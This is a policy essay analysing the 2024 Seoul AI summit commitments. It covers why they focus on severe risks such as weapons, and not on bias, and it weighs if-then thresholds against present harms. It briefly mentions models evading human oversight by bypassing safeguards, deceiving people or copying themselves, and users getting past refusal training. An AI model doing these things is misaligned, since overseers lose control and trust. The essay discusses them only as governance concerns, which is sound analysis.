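The day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union gave examples of severe risks in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement.

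One example was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other was a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, such as by bypassing its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

The ministers' examples of severe risks included deception of overseers, which was not on the White House list. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and also cyberattack, although it had been one of Britain's main subjects at Bletchley and one of the five areas in the White House's testing promise.

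The ministers' statement does not mention bias or discrimination. It mentions privacy, but as a principle for AI safety and security. It also refers to the "full spectrum of AI risks" and to international human rights law. These general references could cover discrimination, but they do not identify it as a severe risk.

The ministers wrote only that severe risks "could be posed" by the capabilities they described, so their examples are not a complete list. The criteria they suggested for assessing risk are also broader than the examples and include foreseeable uses, the setting in which people use a model, and the model's "reach". Reach matters a great deal for discrimination because slight harms can add up across millions of people.

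The statement did not bind the companies, which had made their commitments a day earlier. In the UK government's closing press release, Donelan said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that governments would work together on where risks become severe. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, and in the meantime each company had to decide what "severe" meant.

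### The evidence about the drafters' reasons

Henry de Zoete, who advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024, was Britain's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Neither he nor anyone else involved appears to have published an account of drafting the company commitments. Other British officials have discussed the choice of risks for the Bletchley summit, which is useful but only indirect evidence about Seoul.

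The narrowing has five plausible explanations. Documents support two of them well: that governments left some harms to other forums, and that they built on policies companies already had. The other three rest mostly on inference. They are the difficulty of setting thresholds for bias, the need for wording that firms in many countries could sign, and the companies' own preferences.

### Leaving other harms to other forums

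British officials gave this explanation themselves, at least for Bletchley. It appears in the scope paper and in the UK government's October 2023 press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which referred to a "vast amount of work" on other risks elsewhere. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported similar reasoning from British officials, who saw a need for a separate discussion of frontier models because existing forums mostly dealt with other subjects or with advanced economies.

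For Seoul, the closest evidence is a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. In a single paragraph, they promised to keep supporting the Hiroshima code and took note of the new company commitments. They evidently saw the two as complementary, and the Hiroshima code does name discrimination.

Canada offers a small example of the same division, since its government was apparently content to deal with different harms in different places. François-Philippe Champagne launched the Canadian code in September 2023, which had specific measures on bias but none on weapons. Five weeks later he chaired the Bletchley session on misuse, which covered biological and chemical weapons.

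British officials appear to have seen bias as relevant to safety. When the chair of a committee of MPs asked Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk, he replied, "I think it is a safety risk", according to a transcript from the UK Parliament. He explained that the summit's organisers expected AI to become part of all kinds of social and economic processes. His account fits the scope paper, in which the government accepted that bias was a harm but assigned the work of addressing it to others.

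This explanation has two problems. The first is that the other forums did not cover every country with a signatory. CSIS lists nine countries that attended Bletchley but did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on responsible AI. The nine include China and the United Arab Emirates, which are home to three of the Seoul signatories, including Zhipu.ai and G42. Leaving discrimination to those forums would do little to address it at these companies.

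The other problem is that the Seoul text repeats plenty of promises that companies had already made elsewhere. If the drafters had wanted to avoid duplication, they could have dropped labelling or the security of model weights. A division of labour explains why they added no new duties on bias. It does not really explain why they removed the existing references, which would have taken up only a few more words. (Whether other forums did take up the harms is a separate matter.)

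### Building on the companies' own frameworks

By the Seoul summit, negotiators had a working model for a pledge about thresholds. In September 2023, Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so in October. The UK government said at the time that several firms were already practising capability scaling.

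The Seoul summit extended this practice to more companies. In its closing press release, the UK government said that leading developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Getting sixteen companies to agree to a practice is much easier when several of the largest already follow it.

Documents therefore show that the policies existed, that British officials knew about them, and that the Seoul text closely resembles them. It is safe to infer that the drafters used the policies as a model, which would explain the thresholds, the safeguards tied to them and the stop condition. It may also explain the phrase "severe risks", since policies about dangerous capabilities tend to concentrate on the most serious harms.

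This explanation accounts less well for the harms the text leaves out. The UK government had advised companies to assess "all plausible and consequential risks", and it used fraud as an example of a risk that might need a threshold. Fraud is a present harm, and mostly consists of many fairly small losses. If the drafters modelled the text only on the companies' own frameworks, they covered a narrower range of risks than their government had recommended.

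### The difficulty of setting a threshold for bias

A threshold is of little use if people can't tell when a model has crossed it. The UK government advised companies to choose observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on the result. In the same paper, it warned that bias "can be difficult to define" and that its meaning varies with context. The Seoul text may therefore have concentrated on severe risks because thresholds for bias are harder to set. This is a reasonable inference, but no document connects these two points to the Seoul drafting.

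Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for flats, and 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would pay their rent reliably. A model that picked out exactly those applicants would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it would fail a test that required equal approval rates.

A model that approved 50 people from each group would pass. But it would have to reject at least ten reliable tenants from group A and accept at least ten unreliable ones from group B. People disagree about which model is fairer, and the answer may depend on why the groups differ. A threshold means nothing until someone settles this question, and the developer of a general-purpose model would also have to settle it for loans, job applications and medical care.

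Thresholds for biological weapons also involve difficult measurements, such as how much more a model helps a novice than a textbook does. But hardly anyone disputes that helping the novice is bad, so a company can write down the outcome it wants to avoid even if its tests for it are poor.

The contrast has limits. The British paper expressed doubt that companies could find a set of tests that would reliably detect all the risks they had identified, and it made no exception for weapons. It still supported setting thresholds. A developer could similarly set an imperfect threshold for bias in one common task and revise it later.

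More importantly, two of the cuts did not involve thresholds. A company can report publicly on its model's effects on fairness, or research discrimination, without deciding how much bias is intolerable. Difficulty of measurement might explain why there is no stop condition for bias, but not why the promise on public reporting no longer mentions fairness.

### Wording for firms in many countries

The Seoul signatories included firms from the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, a range the UK government called a world first. General wording makes such agreements easier to reach, because each party can interpret it in its own way. Firms in Abu Dhabi, Beijing and Paris can accept a phrase such as "severe risks" without agreeing on what counts as discrimination.

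A search for wording that everyone could accept would explain why the company text names no harms at all, leaving out weapons as well as bias. A plan to divide harms between forums explains this less well, because the drafters could still have named misuse and loss of control in the company text, as the British government had done in its scope paper.

The evidence for this is indirect. CSIS observed that the cybersecurity discussions at Bletchley seemed to cover only threats from non-state groups, whereas much of the concern in Washington was about China. Frank linked this to China's presence, since an argument between rivals would have undermined the purpose of inviting it. He also thought agreement on biological weapons should be fairly easy, because every country represented at Bletchley belonged to the treaty that bans them. The ministers in Seoul later referred to the same treaty, and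 their example involving weapons mentioned only non-state actors.

On this evidence, diplomacy may have influenced which severe risks governments discussed, but it is less clear that discrimination was an obstacle. According to the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, the White House consulted twenty governments, including South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Britain, about its commitments before announcing them in July 2023. Consultation does not show that these governments agreed, and companies may have held different views, but all four governments had a stake in the Seoul text and had encountered a list that included bias.

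China was not one of the twenty, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which mentions bias mitigation and privacy among the matters governments need to address. ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview about the summit, advertises "surprising commonalities in China's perspectives on AI safety". There is therefore little reason to think a brief reference to bias would have driven Zhipu.ai away, although a firm might object to a specific duty even if its government would accept the general principle behind it.

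### The companies' own preferences

The least flattering explanation is that companies preferred to take on duties about dangers that might never materialise rather than harms their products were already causing. Testing for bias can produce embarrassing results straight away, and may give people evidence to sue with. A promise to stop at some future threshold requires little of a company until a model approaches that threshold, which the company itself sets.

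Critics made related accusations about the earlier summit at Bletchley. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) reports that Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute warned against using frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating established harms. According to CSIS, many people in civil society went further and thought that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety. These claims concern the motives behind that summit, and neither source offers evidence about the Seoul negotiations.

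The companies' public actions are mixed evidence on whether they preferred to focus on severe risks. Anthropic said it had been "pleased to advocate for and join" the White House commitments, which name discrimination, but it said this in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a post about testing models for dangers to national security. Apple accepted the White House commitments in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, so at least one large company was still willing to make promises about bias.

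OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) gives some idea of how one signatory understood the Seoul text. The company discussed its work on "frontier risks" separately from its work on a wide range of "non-frontier risks". It also listed societal harms, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, among the areas where outside experts help it identify risks. OpenAI thus treated present harms as a separate category but still claimed credit for working on them, which suggests that it did not mean to neglect them.

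None of this rules out lobbying, since a company could test for bias on its own terms and still ask negotiators to keep the subject out of an international pledge. The best evidence would be an earlier draft of the Seoul text that mentioned fairness, together with a company's request to remove that mention. Neither appears to be public, so lobbying remains only a suspicion.

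## The case for confining a pledge to severe risks

The Seoul drafters may have been right to concentrate on severe risks. Some of the best arguments for doing so come from supporters of "if-then commitments", which work like the thresholds in the Seoul text. If a model gains a given dangerous capability, the company must have specific safeguards in place or delay the model.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments with METR in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). According to the LessWrong article *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*.

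Karnofsky's main example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in weapons. A model reaches the threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", if its advice could give this person a substantial chance (more than 10%, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about the future could accept this compromise. Those who expect the capability soon would get safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away would be agreeing to little more than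 some tests.

The claim is that a promise to stop suits some harms better than others. Someone can accept it without thinking that discrimination matters less than weapons.

### Irreversible harms

Some harms are so hard to reverse that a developer has to act before release. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, users can sometimes talk a model out of its restrictions, and anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. If a company publishes a model's weights and then learns that the model can give competent advice on weapons, it cannot recall the copies.

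Safeguards may also take longer to develop than the capabilities that make them necessary. A company that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years can start hiring security staff now instead of waiting until after the first attack.

Suppose a biased hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 people a month and someone discovers this after three months. Some of those 3,000 people may never recover what they lost, but correcting the model protects everyone who applies afterwards. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, most of the deaths may follow from that one incident, and withdrawing the model will not stop the infection from spreading. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments fit poorly with risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and thinks "noticing and reacting" may work better for those.

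Irreversibility is a strong argument for putting weapons under a stop condition, but it would also apply to some present harms. Once people have copied a sexual deepfake, the victim can't recall it, just as a company can't recall published weights. A developer can prevent some of these images by testing and restricting its image generator before release.

People also can't react to bias unless someone notices it, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the employer's software rated other people. Public reports on fairness, which the White House signatories promised and the Seoul text does not mention, are one way to make bias easier to notice. The argument therefore supports leaving most discrimination out of the stop condition, but not out of the pledge altogether.

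### The gap in existing law

Existing law already covered much AI discrimination when companies made their first pledges. In May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, issued guidance on AI hiring tools. The guidance, *Title VII and AI* (2023), discusses how Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to these tools. Title VII is legally binding, although the guidance is not.

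Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* why such an old law still works. The Civil Rights Act's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that test is the same whether a person or a machine scores the CV.

The law did much less to address AI-aided weapons or loss of control. Countries could already punish people for making biological weapons, but prison may not deter someone planning mass murder, and such laws do not tell an AI developer what to test for. Governments were still at the stage of describing the danger. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes a US executive order of late 2023 that referred to AI that could help non-experts make such weapons or could evade human control. A voluntary pledge therefore adds more here than in areas where it partly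 repeats a statute.

The argument is only as good as the law in each country and its enforcement, and the Seoul signatories operate in many countries. Even in the United States, Burrows calls civil rights law "one of the few existing tools" for holding users of automated hiring systems accountable, and warns that the Trump administration is attacking a central part of it. A pledge that relies on other rules to deal with discrimination becomes weaker whenever those rules do, and the companies need not change a word of it. (Whether existing law did in fact fill this role is a separate question.)

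### What developers can test

Developers are usually best placed to find dangerous capabilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, a model that seems harmless in one test may show a dangerous ability when testers word their requests differently, train it further or give it more tools. Good testing therefore requires time and researchers who know how to get the best performance from a model. The developer has such people and has the weights before anyone else. Outsiders can contribute, as the UK AI Safety Institute did in 2024 when it showed how easily users could get past the restrictions on leading models. But they can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access.

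Discrimination often arises later, when an organisation uses the model. An employer decides where to advertise a job, what to tell the model about it and how many people to interview. Each decision can change how different groups fare, and the developer may never learn who was hired. Federal guidelines on hiring, as published by the EEOC (2024), place duties on the "user" of a selection procedure, who should keep records of its effects by race, sex and ethnic group.

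Responsibility for discrimination does not divide neatly between developers and employers, because a model may acquire a bias in training that then affects hiring at every employer that uses it. A developer can test for this before release by giving the model identical CVs under different names. The developer cannot easily measure all the discrimination its model will cause, but it can find some of it, and it may be the only party able to retrain the model.

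### Short lists and the promise to stop

Properly testing a model against a threshold is expensive. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky begins with an ideal experiment in which researchers would ask capable amateurs to produce and release a weapon, give only some of them access to the model, and compare how often the two groups succeeded. Nobody could responsibly run this experiment, so he describes several substitutes.

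One substitute is to have volunteers practise the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless pathogen. Another is to let volunteers text a human expert, find out where the expert's help matters most, and turn those conversations into quick tests for a model. Most developers used even simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly on them is probably some way from the threshold.

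A company might do all this well for three or four dangers, but probably not for twenty. With that many, it would presumably run a few quick tests for each and write a paragraph about the results, a token effort that would still technically satisfy a promise to give each danger attention.

A long list of harms also makes a promise to stop less believable. Every general-purpose model probably shows bias in some task, so a company that promised never to release a biased model would have to release nothing or break its promise. If it broke that promise, its promise about weapons would look less reliable too.

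The four government-backed texts fit this argument, since the one that lists the most harms sets mostly mild duties, but four texts are too few to prove much. The cost of testing is a better reason to keep the list short.

The case for confining a pledge to severe risks supports a short list of harms, but the Seoul text has no list. Karnofsky's example specifies the weapon's effects and the attacker's budget, education and available time. A pledge modelled on that example would be narrow and would name the harms it covers.

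### The four-fifths rule as a threshold for bias

Bias can have a threshold, at least in hiring. Four US agencies adopted a numerical one in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. This contradicts a stronger version of the argument, that bias cannot have a threshold whatever the length of the list.

The threshold is known as the four-fifths rule. Under the EEOC text, if a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who succeed) is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the hiring process disadvantages that group.

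Suppose an employer's AI tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Agencies would generally count this as evidence of adverse impact because it is below 0.8. If the tool still selected 50 from group A, it would have to select at least 40 from group B to reach a ratio of 0.8.

The rule has exceptions because a ratio can mislead. With ten applicants in each group, selecting five from one and three from the other would also give a ratio of 0.6, but the difference is two people and could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, selecting 5,000 and 4,500 would give 0.9, which passes, but the difference is 500 people and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a large difference based on small numbers, and may act on a smaller one that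 is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

A tool that fails the test may still be lawful, because the employer can defend it with evidence of its validity, such as data showing that its scores predict job performance. The rule therefore works much like an if-then commitment, in which failing a numerical test triggers a duty to justify the tool. This partly avoids the dispute over which definition of fairness is right, because the agencies do not have to assume that both groups are equally qualified. Qualifications come up when the employer defends the tool.

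This works because the employer is filling a particular job from a known group of applicants, and each applicant is either selected or not. A general-purpose model has no single decision to measure. One user may ask it to rank CVs, while others ask it to explain algebra or translate a letter, and most of these uses have no selection rate.

Even in hiring, the ratio depends on choices the developer doesn't make. Suppose a model rates 100 applicants from each of two groups as strong, fair or weak. It rates 20 people strong and 40 fair in group A, and 10 strong and 40 fair in group B. Two employers then use the same ratings differently.

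| Whom the employer interviews | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants rated strong | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Applicants rated strong or fair | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths test and the second passes, although the model and the applicants are the same. A developer testing the model before release would not know which result to expect.

A company could fix the test conditions itself. For example, it could have the model shortlist a fifth of a standard set of CVs for each of ten common jobs, then apply the 0.8 limit to the results. But a model that passed might still discriminate when judging loan applications, so a company that promised only this could not claim to have set a general limit on discrimination. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons have a similar weakness, since its help with one pathogen may not predict its help with another,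 but the problem is much worse for bias because the range of uses is so wide.

A numerical limit can also lead people to correct the number without correcting the cause. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, makes a related objection to the guidelines. It argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results regardless of intent come under pressure to make decisions based on race. A developer could likewise raise one group's scores until the model passed, without making it better at recognising good applicants.

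### The rule's official standing in December 2026

On that reasoning, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. Announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said that to justify a hiring practice, employers need only show that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. That standard is much easier to meet than the one in the guidelines.

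According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to finalize its withdrawal of the guidelines' interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule, in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final withdrawal appears to have followed by early December, so the rule is apparently still official guidance, although the government rejects its legal basis.

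The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has already removed the guidelines from its own regulations. The change took effect on 31 July and should make little practical difference to private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Title VII would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn. As the National Law Review explains, applicants and state agencies could still bring cases over unequal results, and courts might keep using the guidelines' principles. An AI company could still adopt the 0.8 ratio in a voluntary pledge, but it might hesitate to use a figure from guidelines that the Justice Department says push employers towards racial discrimination.

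### Vague thresholds that companies set themselves

Thresholds for severe risks can be vague too. Even Karnofsky's careful example in the Carnegie Endowment paper leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The paper cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 as a reference point. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be far smaller but still horrifying, and a company could set its threshold above or below that number. Government agencies chose the 80% figure in the hiring example, but the Seoul commitments leave the choice to each company, which has an obvious incentive to choose a threshold and tests that its next product will pass.

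Thresholds may also move as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines a pledge someone might have written in 2020. One of its conditions for pausing AI development is that a model appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post points out that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and calls for a pause. This imaginary pledge bound no company, and its conditions are looser than Karnofsky's, but it illustrates how a capability that seems intolerable in advance can come to seem normal once a popular product has it.

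Karnofsky also allows for "escape clauses", which would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival were close to building a more capable model. His reason is that a careful company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a careless one. But the clause would release the company in the kind of race where people would most want it to stop.

He answers the complaint about vagueness by treating the first commitments as drafts. He describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expects many of the early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Publishing a rough threshold gives researchers something to design tests for and critics something to criticize. Companies can also allow for error by acting when a model seems close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same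 Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

He largely accepts the complaint that companies set their own limits. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he writes that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and that regulators should eventually be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. Until then, he wants government safety institutes to propose their own thresholds so that people can compare them with the companies'. In September 2024, he thought practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then regulation, in as little as about two years.

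This is a reasonable answer on vagueness. It is less reassuring about who sets the limits, because a company can loosen a draft as easily as tighten it, and under a voluntary pledge nobody can overrule the company. The answer also supports a broader pledge, since companies could publish a rough threshold for bias in hiring and improve it in the same way. Supporters of a narrow pledge would do better to argue that severe harms are irreversible than that severe risks are easier to measure.

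## The case for naming present harms

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners complained in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that the event was "overly focused" on remote dangers. The letter's supporters included Britain's Trades Union Congress, its American counterpart the AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Consumers International, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now", and gave examples such as algorithms firing workers and lenders unfairly profiling people by postcode.

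The letter was about a conference and predated the Seoul commitments by almost seven months. But those commitments turned many of the conference's priorities into company promises, so most of the objections apply to them too.

### Harms with known victims

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar complaint more diplomatically in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She began by accepting that AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger millions of people and required global action. She then described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples included a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris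 on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris used "existential" loosely, to mean the ruin of one person's life, whereas researchers who write about existential risk usually mean human extinction. Her argument requires only that people judge severity partly from the victim's position, not that the two harms be equally bad. The Seoul phrase "severe risks" can be read as allowing this. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made the same point about existing systems that the summit left out as "low risk", asking for whom the risk was low.

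Some people who shared her concerns disliked her vocabulary. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". "Unsafe" is an odd description of an algorithm that works exactly as its makers intended and still dismisses workers unfairly.

There is also evidence of present harms. The *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, referred to "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms. Twelve organisations and individuals who attended Bletchley signed it, and they thought this evidence was already enough to justify mandatory testing. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the statement did not come only from people who dismissed such risks.

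Evidence of past harm helps a company write a test. If a hiring tool has already marked women down, the tester knows which CVs to compare. Someone testing for loss of control first has to work out what the early signs would look like.

The contrast between real and imaginary harms was always too sharp, though. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned against "speculative discourses" about existential threats, but "speculative" describes extinction better than it describes weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

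The World Internet Conference reported in 2026 that misuse of frontier AI had already done considerable harm, so the contrast between present harms and hypothetical severe risks is now weaker. Critics who relied on severe risks being hypothetical have lost much of their argument. The argument based on the victims of present harms still holds, because people like the man in Harris's example, who lost his health plan, are harmed no matter how dangerous newer models become.

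### Tests, budgets and published results

If a pledge leaves out a harm, the company may not test for it, budget for it or publish results on it. Safety teams compete with other teams for staff and computing time. If the company has publicly promised to address bias, a manager who wants those resources for work on bias can point to the promise, and so can outsiders.

There is some evidence that companies need the push. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society about how developers test their models. It published its findings in *Safety first?* (2024), four days before companies made the Seoul commitments. The institute reports that commercial incentives lead large technology companies to favour tests of performance and of problems that could damage their reputation over tests for problems that might do more harm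 to society. It also found that the usual testing methods are particularly poor at assessing how AI affects minority communities.

Bias can damage a company's reputation too. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's decision in February 2024 to take a Gemini image feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". But everyone could see those pictures, whereas biased rankings of tenants or job applicants mostly stay hidden, so companies' concern for their reputation does much less to prevent them.

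Vallor and Luger give two examples from older technologies. Car makers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure they were accurate on darker skin, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels. In both cases engineers had thought about safety, but not for everyone. The examples are good evidence that people overlook what they don't test for, but weaker evidence that a voluntary promise would have changed the tests.

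The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that a policy works only if the harm it addresses is described accurately, because a chatbot that talks to children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. By that standard, the Seoul promise to research "societal risks" is too general for anyone to know what it requires.

One objection to this case is that the White House text named bias but did not define success. Suppose two signatories test whether their models favour CVs with certain names. The first tries 20 pairs of CVs, finds no difference and reports that. The second tries 10,000 pairs, finds that the model shortlists 50% of one group and 46% of the other, and publishes the figures. Both have kept the promise to test and report, but the more careful company gets the bad publicity. The first company's test could hardly have found the same gap, since 4% of 20 CVs is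 less than one CV.

If a commitment names a harm but not how to measure it, a company may therefore get credit for a shallow test. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, saw "good stuff" in the process behind the White House text but called its content "a bit of a mixed bag" (Common Dreams, 2023). Still, researchers can add a measure to an existing promise without first having to persuade companies to make one.

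### Systems that "frontier" leaves out

Critics also objected to the word "frontier", partly because of its origin. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traces "frontier AI" to an OpenAI paper of July 2023. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum. Jack Stilgoe of University College London took this as a sign that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. According to Making Science Public (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked Stilgoe for his source and pointed to a paper that he thought gave the first proper definition.

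The term's effect matters more than its origin. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. At the time, the Forum's definition covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which excluded everything on the market. The White House promises about particular models had a similar limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the products they did not cover.

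The wording at Bletchley and Seoul was "match or exceed", which covered the best existing models. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its main examples.

| System in use in late 2023 | "Exceed" | "Match or exceed" |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable chatbot model | Outside | Inside |
| An older, weaker chatbot model | Outside | Outside |
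| A program that only ranks job applicants | Outside | Outside |
| Facial recognition for police | Outside | Outside |

The word "frontier" therefore exempts most systems in use from the Seoul commitments, but not all of them. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argue that this exemption is a mistake because risk depends heavily on where people use a system, not only on its capabilities. Systems far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting.

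This is also a problem for the critics. Two of Harris's examples, an insurer's algorithm and facial recognition, need not be frontier AI or come from a company that signed anything in Seoul. Adding only the word "discrimination" would not have made the text cover them. Her deepfake example raises a different problem, because none of the four texts names deepfakes.

The definition also excludes some severe risks. The system in the chemical weapons demonstration designed only molecules, so it was not general-purpose and would fall outside the Seoul text however dangerous it was. The plans for Bletchley had at least allowed for a few "very specific narrow systems".

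### How companies might gain from attention to future models

Many critics suspect that companies benefit when governments worry about future models. Peta Masters said in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* that it was in developers' interests to exaggerate both the abilities and the dangers of their products, "to keep themselves in the driver's seat". She is making claims about both what companies gain and what they are trying to do, and the first can be true without the second.

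The claim about effect runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials, journalists and researchers have limited time to spend on AI.
2. Warnings about very powerful future models take up a good deal of it.
3. Governments therefore write rules and pledges mainly about those models, and rely on the companies that build them for advice.
4. Products already on sale face fewer new duties than they otherwise would.
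5. Companies gain from this, and people whom those products harm lose.

Talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies whatever they intend. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists several ways this happens. Such talk makes the companies' technology seem powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and it lets companies appear to call for regulation while their less dramatic products avoid it. Some of the people the paper describes want safety researchers to acknowledge that companies benefit whether or not the danger is real. Sincere academics may therefore help companies without meaning to.

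The third step has the best support. *Regulatory capture* is when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed rules for the most capable models, warned that advice from companies could bias those rules in the industry's favour, and recommended consulting academics and civil society first.

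According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the Bletchley summit met at the British Library because they weren't invited to the summit itself. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, was one of the few civil society representatives who attended. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the ministers and executives there that people without a direct financial interest should lead the discussion.

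The first two steps are less secure, because attention to one danger may not reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They point out that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. Experiments can test whether warnings about catastrophe really crowd out other concerns, but a few Californian bills can't settle it. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

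A pledge is a simpler case, because readers can see what its text leaves out without measuring public attention. The seven companies that signed only in Seoul avoided any promise on bias. This benefited them regardless of news coverage, but the benefit was fairly small because the promises they avoided were so mild.

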